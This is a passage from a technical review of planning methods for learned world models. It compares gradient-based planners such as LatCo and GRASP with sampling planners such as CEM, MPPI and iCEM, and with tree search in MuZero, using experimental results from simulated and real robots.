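| Window close | 49 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Drawer close | 46 | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| Pushing | 38 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Thermos | 37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer | 13 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

On the first five tasks, each agent trained its model on data that its own planner had collected, so a planner that seldom earned a reward also had fewer successes to learn from. The gap on these tasks therefore reflects the data as well as the search. For Thermos and Hammer, all agents started from the same recordings, which included successes, and LatCo still performed much better, although its Thermos result has a spread of 21 points. LatCo lost its advantage on two of three standard control tasks with frequent rewards and a horizon of 12. Gradient descent on the actions scored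 756 on Reacher against LatCo's 559, and CEM scored 326 on a running robot against LatCo's 245.

LatCo performs better partly because it can violate the dynamics early in the optimisation. When Rybkin and colleagues started with high penalties for violating them, success on the button task fell from 55 to 38 percent, still well above CEM's 13 percent. LatCo also uses a second-order solver, which converged 10 to 100 times faster than gradient descent. The solver's computation grows only linearly with the horizon, but like DDP it needs the full state Jacobians, which are very large for DINO-WM.

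A planner that optimises states directly can also represent uncertainty about them. In a small test, one goal always gave a reward of 1, and another gave 20 with a probability of 65 percent and −40 otherwise, an average of −1. CEM preferred the risky goal because it kept the luckiest samples. Standard LatCo, which plans with a single predicted future, visited both goals about equally often. A version that optimised a mean and a variance for each state chose the safe goal.

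### States that no action produces

Letting the states vary creates a weakness that is easiest to see in a model with one flaw. Suppose the state in the two-push problem has a second entry $n$ that is zero in all the training data. The model predicts the next position as $s + u + 1000n$ and the next $n$ as zero. Its predictions are perfect on the training data, and a rollout never triggers the flaw because no push changes $n$.

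A planner with free states can set $n$ itself. If the middle state and both pushes start at zero, the derivative of the loss is −6 for the second push and −6,000 for $n$, so gradient descent changes $n$ first. At $n = 0.003$ the model predicts reaching the goal without any push. The only remaining mismatch is in $n$, and it adds 0.000009 to the loss, so the planner has almost minimised the loss with a plan that does nothing.

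Psenka and colleagues found the same behaviour in a learned model. They took three states far from the goal, set the action to zero and moved each state a small step along the gradient. From the altered states, the model predicted the goal in one step. This resembles an adversarial example in image recognition, where a barely visible change to a picture makes a classifier give the wrong label. *GRASP*, a poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), attributes this to the fact that recorded states fill only a thin surface within the space of possible latent states. Training determines the model's predictions on that surface but does little to limit how sharply they change in directions that leave it.

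Ignoring the model's derivatives with respect to the state would remove this problem. But Psenka and colleagues prove (stated informally here) that if a differentiable loss has its minima exactly at the plans that obey the dynamics, for every possible model, then its gradient must depend on these derivatives.

The proof uses a plan of two steps. If the gradient for the middle state doesn't depend on that change, the loss can't depend on the second prediction. Consider two models that make the same predictions for the first step but differ in which middle state leads to the goal. Their correct plans differ but their loss is the same, so its minima are wrong for at least one of them.

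### GRASP

Psenka and colleagues' planner, GRASP, gives up exact minima for most of the search and regularly corrects the result. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|f_\theta(\bar s_{t-1},a_t)-s_t\|^2+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|f_\theta(\bar s_{t-1},a_t)-z_g\|^2,$$

where the bar means that the software treats the input state as a constant when it computes derivatives. Each state moves towards the prediction from the state before it, and can no longer move to wherever the model would make a favourable prediction. With the first sum alone, the states would settle onto the rollout of the current actions, wherever it led. The second sum therefore pulls every single prediction towards the goal.

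This pull makes the planner greedy. In the two-push problem, minimising GRASP's loss gives a first push of 3 and a second of 0, which gets as close as possible to the goal on the first push. Psenka and colleagues show that with a linear model the search converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the horizon, but always to a greedy plan. Such a plan is wrong when the way to the goal is a detour through a door.

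Optimising the states as well as the actions is not enough by itself to find a door in a wall. GRASP starts with the states on a straight line from start to goal, plus some noise, and with all actions at zero. If the line crosses a wall, only the step through the wall is impossible, but there may be no small change to any state or action that reduces the mismatch between the states and the model's predictions. GRASP therefore adds fresh random noise to the states in every round, which can free the search when it is stuck. Each state is also pulled towards the model's prediction, which keeps the noise within a band around that prediction, whereas noise added during a rollout can build up from step to step.

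After every 100 of these rounds, GRASP rolls out the current actions from the true start, replaces the guessed states with the resulting states, and takes 25 ordinary gradient steps on the actions alone to reduce the final distance to the goal. The gradients for these steps pass through the whole chain of state Jacobians, which the rest of the method avoids.

The poster describes gradients with respect to actions as trustworthy because actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them thoroughly. But data can cover the actions thoroughly without including several actions tried from the same state, and Psenka and colleagues did not compare the model's action gradients with the simulator's.

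### Results on PushT

The main test used DINO-WM on PushT, with 500 trials per setting and no replanning. The horizon is measured in single actions. Each model step covers five actions, so a rollout of 80 actions takes 16 model calls. Each cell gives the success rate and the median time over successful trials.

| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35.3 s | 51.0%, 18.0 s | 15.0%, 598.0 s | 59.0%, 8.5 s |
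| 50 | 30.2%, 96.2 s | 37.6%, 76.3 s | 4.2%, 1,114.7 s | 43.4%, 15.2 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83.1 s | 16.4%, 146.5 s | 2.0%, 231.5 s | 26.2%, 49.1 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156.1 s | 12.0%, 103.1 s | 0.0% | 16.0%, 79.9 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132.2 s | 6.4%, 161.3 s | 0.0% | 10.4%, 58.9 s |

At 40 actions, the difference in success rate between CEM and GRASP is within sampling error, but GRASP's median time is about a quarter of CEM's. GRASP's lead in success rate is clearest at 60 actions, but at 80 it fails nine times out of ten. LatCo's poor results are consistent with free states working poorly in a very large latent space, though Psenka and colleagues also note that they used LatCo in a different setting from the original.

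For shorter plans, GRASP has little advantage beyond speed. At 30 actions on PushT, it succeeded in 75.2 percent of trials with a median time of 9.1 seconds, while CEM succeeded in 76.0 percent with a median of 23.6 seconds. On Wall at the same horizon, GRASP succeeded in 95 percent of trials and CEM in all of them, both with a median time of 2.1 seconds.

Psenka and colleagues also removed parts of GRASP one at a time, on PushT with 40 actions:

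| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 59.0% |
| No full-rollout steps | 1.6% |
| 10 full-rollout steps instead of 25 | 48.0% |
| 50 full-rollout steps | 58.0% |
| No noise on the states | 54.8% |
| Twice the noise | 50.6% |
| State gradients left in | 46.6% |

The free states almost never produce a working plan by themselves. Ordinary gradient descent reaches 51.0 percent success without them, so at 40 actions they add eight points and cut the median time by about half. Stopping the state gradients adds 12 points, which supports the claim that those gradients do harm. The benefit of noise is small enough to be due to chance. A gradient planner with noise in an ordinary rollout and a goal cost at every step reached 55.8 percent, and GRASP's result is within that planner's 4.4-point margin of error. GRASP's main advantage at 40 actions is therefore its speed.

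The ICML poster adds five tests on newer world models, and GRASP beat CEM and gradient descent in all of them. For plans of 75 actions with LeWM, GRASP reached 70 percent on Reacher, against 42 for gradient descent and 38 for CEM. Its lead over CEM was much smaller on Cube, at 68 percent against 64. Four of the five tests used a modified GRASP, for instance with CEM in place of the full-rollout gradient steps. The poster gives no trial counts for these tests.

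According to the February 2026 version of the paper, all its success rates measure success under the learned world model. The poster repeats the PushT figures without stating whether they come from the model or the simulator. Success in the model is a fair way to compare searches, because every planner uses the same model and a higher rate means the planner more often finds actions that succeed in it. It doesn't measure how many of those plans would work when executed, which LatCo's original experiments did test. At 80 actions, GRASP found 52 plans that succeeded in the model and gradient descent found 32. If all 32 worked in the simulator but more than 20 of GRASP's failed there, gradient descent would be the better planner.

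## How do sampling planners find good actions without gradients?

Sampling planners draw many action sequences, run each through the world model and compare the predicted costs. They need only those costs from the model, not derivatives, so it doesn't matter whether the cost has a useful slope. CEM, one of these planners, succeeded about as often as GRASP on plans of 30 and 40 actions.

The simplest of them, random shooting, draws $N$ sequences from a fixed distribution and returns the one with the lowest predicted cost:

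$$\mathbf{u}^\star=\arg\min_{j=1,\dots,N} C(\mathbf{u}_j).$$

When plans are drawn independently, the results of earlier draws don't improve later ones. Suppose a plan works if every number in it falls in the better half of its range. For a single two-dimensional action, one draw in four works. A plan of 25 such actions contains 50 numbers, so only about one draw in $10^{15}$ works.

### CEM: moving the samples towards the best candidates

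Reuven Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Under random sampling a good plan is a rare event too, and CEM makes it less rare by changing the distribution it samples from. In each round it draws $N$ candidates from a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation for every number in the plan. It ranks them by predicted cost, keeps the best $K$ as the elite set $E_i$, and refits the Gaussian to them. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, write the update as

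$$\mu_{i+1}=\mathrm{mean}(E_i),\qquad \sigma_{i+1}=\max\{\mathrm{sd}(E_i),\,\sigma_{\min}\}.$$

For example, suppose a plan is a single number $u$ with cost $(u-2)^2$. The search starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and draws six samples in the first round. The last column of the table is for MPPI, explained in the next part.

| Sample | Cost | Weight in CEM with two elites | Weight in MPPI with temperature 1 |
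|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 10.24 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| −0.4 | 5.76 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 3.61 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 1.96 | 0 | 0.092 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.291 |
| 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.597 |

The elites are 1.1 and 1.7, so the new mean is 1.4 and the new standard deviation is 0.3. The mean has moved 70 percent of the way to the optimum. But the optimum is two standard deviations away, as it was at the start, so only about 2 percent of the next samples will reach it.

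The search can narrow too early because the spread of the elites measures how close they are to each other, not how close they are to the optimum. In a typical batch of six, the two highest samples lie about 0.64 and 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If every later batch is typical, the mean moves to 1.69, 1.78 and 1.80 while the standard deviation falls to 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. The search ends near 1.82, although the cost keeps falling until 2.

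The floor $\sigma_{\min}$ prevents this premature narrowing. With a floor of 0.05, the mean keeps rising by almost 0.05 per round and goes from 1.78 to the optimum in about five more rounds. Larger batches with more elites also help. Planners also commonly use momentum, which mixes the old mean and width into the new ones, because a small elite set gives poor estimates of so many numbers.

A bad refit early on can affect the whole search. Cai and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". They drew a first batch of 256 candidates, executed every one in the simulator, and refitted the Gaussian to the 32 with the lowest true cost instead of the 32 that the model ranked best. They used the model for all later rankings. The final plan had a lower true cost in all 12 combinations of task and training run. On average, the improvement for the walker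 was about a third of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of true cost in the first batch, and for the cheetah it was about three quarters of that gap. The experiment measures how much one refit matters, but it isn't a practical remedy because a robot can't try 256 plans before choosing one.

Planners also differ in what they return at the end. In the example, the mean, 1.4, has a cost of 0.36, while the best sample has a cost of 0.09. The mean can be a bad plan even when every elite is good. If one elite passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into it. Many versions therefore return the best candidate they found.

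When the agent replans, it can start the new search from the old plan, shifted by one step. This saves work if the old plan was good. *Sample-efficient Real-time Planning with Curiosity Cross-Entropy Method and Contrastive Learning (2023)* instead resets the Gaussian to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before every action, to keep the search from getting stuck in a poor local optimum.

### MPPI: averaging all candidates

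Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) has no cutoff between elites and the rest. It averages all candidates, with weights that fall exponentially with cost:

$$\mu_{i+1}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{u}_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\exp\!\left(-\frac{C_j-C_{\min}}{\lambda}\right).$$

Subtracting the lowest cost $C_{\min}$ keeps the exponentials in a range the computer can handle without changing the average. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how selective the planner is. With $\lambda=1$, the six samples give a mean of 1.39, almost the same as CEM's 1.4. With $\lambda=0.1$ the mean is 1.70, very close to the best sample, and with $\lambda=10$ it is 0.60.

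The basic version keeps the width of the noise fixed. If the planner also refits the width using the same weights, the new width is 0.42, compared with 0.3 for CEM, because weaker candidates still get a little weight. The optimum is then about one and a half standard deviations from the mean.

CEM uses only the order of the costs, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. For MPPI, the same change has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. A temperature that suits one task may therefore be far too selective for another with larger costs.

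At high temperatures, MPPI becomes a form of gradient descent. Its exponential weighting is then nearly linear in the cost, so the mean changes by approximately $-(\sigma^2/\lambda)\,\hat g_0$, where $\hat g_0$ is the zeroth-order gradient estimate, computed only from costs, that appeared in the discussion of contact.

### Why rough costs do less harm, and long plans more

The rippled bowl where gradient descent failed shows why sampling works better on rough costs. The bowl contributes 0.25 to the cost at $x=5$ and only 0.01 at $x=1$. The ripple can change this difference by at most 0.2, so a sampling planner ranks $x=1$ as better however steep the ripple is. The ripple can reverse the ranking only of candidates that lie close together, which is mostly a problem late in the search, when the samples cover a narrow range.

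Jumps are also less of a problem for sampling planners. In the stuck-block example, CEM finds the right direction if at least one sampled push is strong enough to free the block. If none is, all the costs are equal and the ranking is arbitrary. A sampling planner therefore also gets stuck on flat regions that are wider than its sampling noise.

The main weakness of these planners is that they need many samples. A plan consists of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the horizon times the action dimension. CEM selects whole sequences, so a selected sequence, or elite, can contain poor actions that good ones outweigh. Suppose the cost depends linearly and equally strongly on each number, and CEM keeps the best tenth of the candidates. The elite mean of each number then shifts by about $1.75/\sqrt{D}$ standard deviations towards lower cost, while chance shifts it by about $1/\sqrt{K}$ standard deviations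 in either direction, where $K$ is the number of elites.

For one number and ten elites, the useful shift is 1.75 and the random one 0.32. For 100 numbers, the useful shift falls to 0.175, which is smaller than the random one. Making the two equal takes about 33 elites, or 330 candidates per round. On a cost with a steady slope, the number of candidates needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $D$. If only a tiny share of sequences lowers the cost at all, it grows exponentially, as in random shooting. A longer horizon also means more computation per candidate, because the model has to predict more steps.

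A gradient, by comparison, gains only one entry for each number added to the plan. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) give this as a reason for using gradients when the action dimension is high. The section on equal computation compares planners that combine sampling with gradients.

### iCEM: smoother noise and a memory

CEM draws each action independently, so the actions in a candidate sequence often change direction from one step to the next. If each of 25 pushes moves an object one unit left or right at random, the object typically ends about five units from where it started, whereas 25 pushes in the same direction would move it 25 units. Independent sampling almost never produces a sequence that consistent.

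Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, proposed iCEM, which draws noise that is correlated over time. It starts from independent noise $a$, splits it into frequencies with a Fourier transform $\mathcal F$, and weakens the high ones:

$$\bar a=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left[f^{-\beta/2}\,\mathcal F[a]\right].$$

With $\beta=0$ the noise is independent, and larger values make it smoother. On a simulated humanoid that had to stand up from the floor, iCEM found successful action sequences with a spectrum close to $\beta=1.5$, whether it sampled with $\beta=2$ or $\beta=4$. The advantage of smooth noise presumably depends on the task, since it would make a movement that needs quick alternation, such as shaking something loose, harder to find.

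The second change is memory, which means that iCEM reuses some of its elites. With the settings of a well-known earlier planner, CEM discards about 55,000 sampled actions each time the agent acts. iCEM instead adds 30 percent of the elites to the next round's candidates. After the agent acts, iCEM also carries the same share into the new search, shifting each action sequence by one step and adding a random last action. Keeping all the elites would narrow the distribution too quickly, because old elites tend to beat the first new samples.

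iCEM also draws fewer candidates in later rounds and clips actions at their limits, which makes it try full-strength actions more often. It executes the first action of the best sequence and puts the mean into the last batch, so that the mean has to compete on cost.

With these changes, iCEM needed 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples than earlier versions of CEM on six simulated tasks. In one task, where a hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target, iCEM succeeded 90 percent of the time with 13.7 times fewer samples. These tests planned with the simulator's own physics, so they measure the quality of the search but not how it behaves when the model is wrong. Pinneri and colleagues also ran iCEM with learned models and report a speed-up without a substantial loss of performance.

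Researchers still use variations of the method. *Bilinear World Models (2026)* sets $\beta$ to 2 and carries the best five sequences from round to round, but resets the mean to zero each time the agent replans.

### TD-MPC2: a short search with a learned estimate of the rest

A planner can avoid long sequences if something else estimates what happens after the horizon. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combine a search over three steps with a learned value, an estimate of all the reward still to come. Their agent has five learned parts: an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy prior that guides the sampling. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, its predicted cost is

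$$C(\mathbf{u})=-\left[\sum_{\ell=0}^{2}\gamma^\ell\,\hat r(z_\ell,u_\ell)+\gamma^3\,Q\big(z_3,\pi(z_3)\big)\right].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $Q$ is the value, and $\pi$ is the policy, which supplies the action after the third step. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 100. The three planned steps contribute 2.97 and the value function contributes the other 97.03. The search therefore relies heavily on the value function, and a later section covers what happens when that function is too optimistic.

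In the simplified form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, three losses train the model to predict the reward, the value and the encoding of the next observation. The model doesn't have to reconstruct images, so its latent state can leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions. But training needs rewards, so unlike DINO-WM, the agent can't take on a new goal from a goal image alone.

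According to Spieler and Behnke, MPPI runs six rounds of 512 three-step candidates for each action, which requires 9,216 model evaluations. They also report that TD-MPC2's policy performs much worse without planning, so even a three-step search helps considerably.

Hansen and colleagues used the same settings for 104 simulated control tasks and report significant improvements over other methods. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks with different bodies and action spaces.

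### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* tested CEM on Franka arms, which are common research robots, in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds a predictor with about 300 million parameters to a frozen video encoder. It was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating such arms remotely. Each action consists of seven numbers that describe changes in the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open.

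The planner looks only one action ahead. It starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each of ten rounds, it draws 800 candidate actions and refits the mean and standard deviation to the best ten. It then returns the final mean. The planner limits each gripper movement to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the training data.

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a policy they had fine-tuned on the whole dataset that V-JEPA 2-AC's recordings came from. Each success rate in the table averages ten trials in each laboratory.

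| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC with CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner did at least as well as the policy on every task. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though picking up an object requires grasping it. These rates are rough because each task had only 20 trials.

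A second comparison replaced the world model with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generation model, fine-tuned on the same kind of robot data. Both ran on one RTX 4090 graphics card, with ten rounds of sampling per action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action with 800 candidates per round, while Cosmos took four minutes with 80. Each candidate therefore took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 with Cosmos. A pick-and-place trial has 18 actions, so planning takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos.

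In the laboratory that ran this comparison, Cosmos reached positions in 80 percent of trials, grasped the box in 20 percent, and never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2-AC reached positions in every trial. It grasped the cup in 60 percent of trials and the box in 20 percent, and completed the pick-and-place in 80 percent of trials with the cup and 50 percent with the box. Since Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates, the gap may come partly from a weaker search. The experiment compares the two models' performance at speeds that are already slow for a robot, and doesn't isolate how well each one predicts.

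#### Camera position and subgoals

V-JEPA 2-AC receives no information about where the camera is, so it has to infer from the image which way the robot will move when told to go "forward". This is harder because the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

They then measured the problem by recording random movements from different camera angles and having the model infer the action for each. The angle between the inferred and true directions grew almost linearly as the camera moved around the table. Replanning can correct part of this error. If a movement has the right length but points 30 degrees off, it leaves 52 percent of the distance to the goal, and a second such movement leaves 27 percent. In the reaching tests, the arm got within 4 centimetres of the goal every time, though by an indirect route. The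 researchers suggest calibrating the model by rotating its actions back, but didn't do so in their experiments.

A plan of one action also can't include a detour. To place a cup, the arm first has to go to the cup, which may not make the scene look any more like the final image. The researchers therefore supplied two intermediate images, one of the grasp and one of the cup near its destination. On a fixed schedule, the planner used the first as its goal for four actions, the second for ten and the final image for four. Someone thus had to break the task down in advance, and CEM only had to find the movements between one image and the next. *V-JEPA 2* reports that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time.

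### Robot planners in 2026

Several later systems keep CEM and change what the model predicts. *Visuo-Tactile World Models (2026)* adds touch to the model's visual input, scores the predicted images against a goal image, and executes the best action sequence on the robot. *DUET-DINO (2026)* predicts the views from a side camera and a wrist camera and sums their distances to two goal images. It divides the sum by the cost of not moving, so a value below 1 means the plan is better than doing nothing. This division doesn't affect which candidates CEM selects as elites, but it would change the weights in MPPI.

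Video-generation models have also become more practical for planning since the Cosmos test. *Cosmos Policy (2026)* fine-tunes a smaller NVIDIA video model to output actions, future states and their value together. After further training on the robot's own attempts, the model can use these predictions to plan, and the paper reports that planning succeeds more often on difficult tasks than the policy alone.

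The most detailed real-robot results come from Mohan, Huang and Potamias (2026), in *DexLatentWorld*. Their model represents the scene as points in space and predicts how they will move. It learned from recordings of human hands and versions of the same motions adapted to eight robot hands. The data had no action labels, so the model infers latent actions, each a list of 32 numbers describing the motion between two moments 0.2 seconds apart. CEM searches over five latent actions, or 160 numbers, with only 64 candidates in each of four rounds. Software then converts the predicted hand motion into joint positions.

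By the estimate given earlier, 13 elites would be far too few for 160 equally important numbers. Starting the search from a Gaussian fitted to latent actions from real hand motions probably helps, because even the first candidates then tend to resemble things a hand can do. The robot executes three of the five steps before planning again.

The test used a UR7e arm with a Sharpa Wave hand, which has 22 finger joints and was not among the hands in training. The arm succeeded in 43 of 50 trials, ten for each task:

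| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Push a tissue box | 100% |
| Push an egg carton | 90% |
| Grasp a bottle | 90% |
| Grasp a scarf | 80% |
| Grasp and lift a cup | 70% |

The setup makes these tasks easier than they look. Before each task, a person put the robot in the goal pose and recorded it, and the objects had to be in consistent places. The cost measures only how far the predicted hand pose is from the recorded one, so the planner never uses the model's prediction of where the object will go. The real-robot test also did not include a comparison with a controller that simply moves the hand to the recorded pose.

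In simulation, the cost for placing an object did include the object's predicted position. Mohan and colleagues' planner succeeded in 90 percent of reaching trials, 92 percent of grasping trials and 60 percent of placing trials, with 50 simulated trials per task. The reported rates for DexWM, an earlier world model for robot hands, were 72, 58 and 28 percent, even though it used 5,120 candidates per plan, 20 times as many as Mohan and colleagues used.

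The latent actions seem to account for little of this lead. In a separate test with 20 trials per task, searching over latent actions succeeded in 100, 90 and 60 percent of trials on the three tasks. Searching over the robot's own hand movements, with the same model and number of candidates, succeeded in 100, 85 and 60 percent.

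## What changes when the actions are discrete choices?

A gradient planner lowers the predicted cost by making small changes to a continuous action, such as the force of a push. If an agent on a grid can only move up, down, left or right, there is no slightly different version of "left" to try, so the predicted cost has no derivative with respect to the choice. The number of possible plans is finite, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. Four actions over ten steps give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences, and 25 steps give about $10^{15}$.

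To handle discrete actions, CEM replaces the Gaussian with a table of action probabilities for each step and refits the table to how often each action occurs among the elites. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses this version on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with five actions and a horizon of 12. The search draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 draws from about 244 million possible sequences. But CEM scores whole sequences, so when many candidates begin with the same moves, the model predicts the results of those moves again for each candidate. A tree search stores each shared beginning once and decides step by step which ones to extend.

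### Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search extends each partial sequence with every possible action, scores the results and keeps only the best few. With four actions and ten sequences kept at each step, planning ten steps takes 340 model calls, while building the full tree takes 1,398,100. *MindJourney* (2025) uses beam search to answer questions about the layout of a scene. Its world model renders what a camera would show after each candidate movement, and a vision-language model scores how much the new views help answer the question.

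Beam search can't return to a partial sequence it has dropped. In the earlier example of a wall with a door, sequences that head for the door look worse at first, so a narrow beam discards them.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the actions it has tried in a tree, so it can return to a neglected branch. It repeats four steps: follow promising actions down the tree, add a new state at the end, estimate the outcome from that state, and update the averages of all the actions along the path. Early versions estimated the outcome by playing random moves from the new state. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that uses a learned value function instead. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched with the actual rules of the game, which MuZero replaced with a learned model.

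### One simulation in MuZero

A simulation is one trip down the tree and back. At each stored state $s$, MuZero chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value of earlier simulations that took action $a$, $N$ is their number, and $P$ is the probability that the policy prior gives to the action. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of visits. This rule, called pUCT, adds a bonus for actions that the policy prior favours and the search has seldom tried. Suppose MuZero has already run nine simulations through the four actions at the start:

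| Action | Visits | Average value | Prior | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Up | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Right | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Down | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

"Up" has the highest score, so the simulation moves to the state stored after "up" and applies the same rule there. Suppose the rule picks "right", which the search has not tried from that state. MuZero expands the tree by calling its dynamics network, which takes the state and the action and returns a reward and a new latent state. A second network then gives the new state a value, say 0.9, and a prior over the next actions.

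The last stage is the backup. If there are no rewards along the way and no discounting, the search includes the 0.9 in the average for each of the two actions on the path. The average for "up" at the start rises to $(3\times0.60+0.9)/4=0.675$, and its visit count rises to four.

MuZero runs 50 simulations per search in Atari video games and 800 in board games, and each simulation calls the dynamics network at most once. It then samples the action to take with probabilities based on the visit counts, and searches again from the next observation. When rewards have no fixed range, MuZero rescales the average values to between 0 and 1 before adding the bonus, which could otherwise be far too large or too small relative to them.

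### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero's model predicts the reward, the value and the policy. It doesn't predict the next image, and unlike DINO-WM's, its latent state doesn't have to match the encoding of the next observation. In training, MuZero applies the model to five recorded actions in a row. It compares the predicted rewards with the rewards that followed, the predicted values with estimates based on later play, and the predicted policies with the visit counts of its own searches. As in TD-MPC2, the latent state needs to hold only what these predictions require. The model has no built-in rules, so MuZero removes illegal moves only at the start of the tree, and a search can continue past the end of a game.

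This was enough for MuZero to play Go slightly better than AlphaZero and to beat R2D2, the strongest earlier Atari agent, on 42 of 57 games. But extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches using the true rules, up to ten seconds per move, although training had used only about a tenth of a second per move. In Atari, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the Atari model is less accurate than the Go model.

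MuZero's dynamics are also deterministic. *CASSANDRA* (2026) handles chance by making each tree node represent a sequence of actions rather than a single state. Each simulation samples new outcomes from the first action onward, so a node's average covers the different states its actions can lead to.

### How the model judges unfamiliar plans

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the model's reward predictions with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The error grew with the number of steps, even for the agents' own behaviour. They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely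 to take.

This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because a plan much better than the current policy usually contains actions the policy would rarely take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later.

To test how this affects search, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior, a setup they call free search. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. Free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. It didn't beat the policy in Breakout.

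The prior also makes search more efficient, but that doesn't seem to be its only benefit. Search without the prior caught up as the number of simulations grew when it used the true dynamics, but the gap didn't close quickly when it used the learned model. In Cart Pole, the prior did lead the search to action sequences on which the model made smaller errors.

But the test was harsher than normal use. Rollouts could last 128 steps in Lunar Lander, where training had covered only ten, and 32 steps in Breakout, where training had covered five. The complete failures may therefore be due as much to long rollouts as to unfamiliar actions.

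Ordinary MCTS doesn't record how uncertain the model is about the values it averages. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) passes this uncertainty up the tree along with the values. During training, it uses the uncertainty to direct the agent towards unfamiliar states, where a wrong prediction produces useful data.

### How much the search contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) removes MuZero's search from different stages of training and use. It tests the resulting variants on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots with discretised actions. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

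| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| To choose actions while collecting data | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and when acting after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it produces better data and better examples for the policy to imitate. When Hamrick and colleagues evaluated the finished agents with and without search, the difference was 7.4 points. Only small-board Go and Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, benefited strongly from search during evaluation.

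More search could also lower the score. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget, which was between 10 and 150 simulations depending on the task. Model error can't be the whole explanation, because replacing the learned model with the real simulator improved the score at the normal budget by only about two points.

The value function is another source of error. Breadth-first search, which tries all actions at one depth before going deeper, did far worse than the policy alone, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to try each of the five moves once and choose the one with the highest value. The simulator gave the exact state after each move, so the errors had to come from the value function. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that it is unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes, and MCTS seldom visits these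 because their prior is low.

These agents faced the same task in training and use, and by the end of training the policy had learned much of what search could find. Planning towards a new goal image doesn't have this advantage unless a policy prior already covers the goal. Hamrick and colleagues tested agents on new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game, where search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply.

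### Turning choices into continuous numbers

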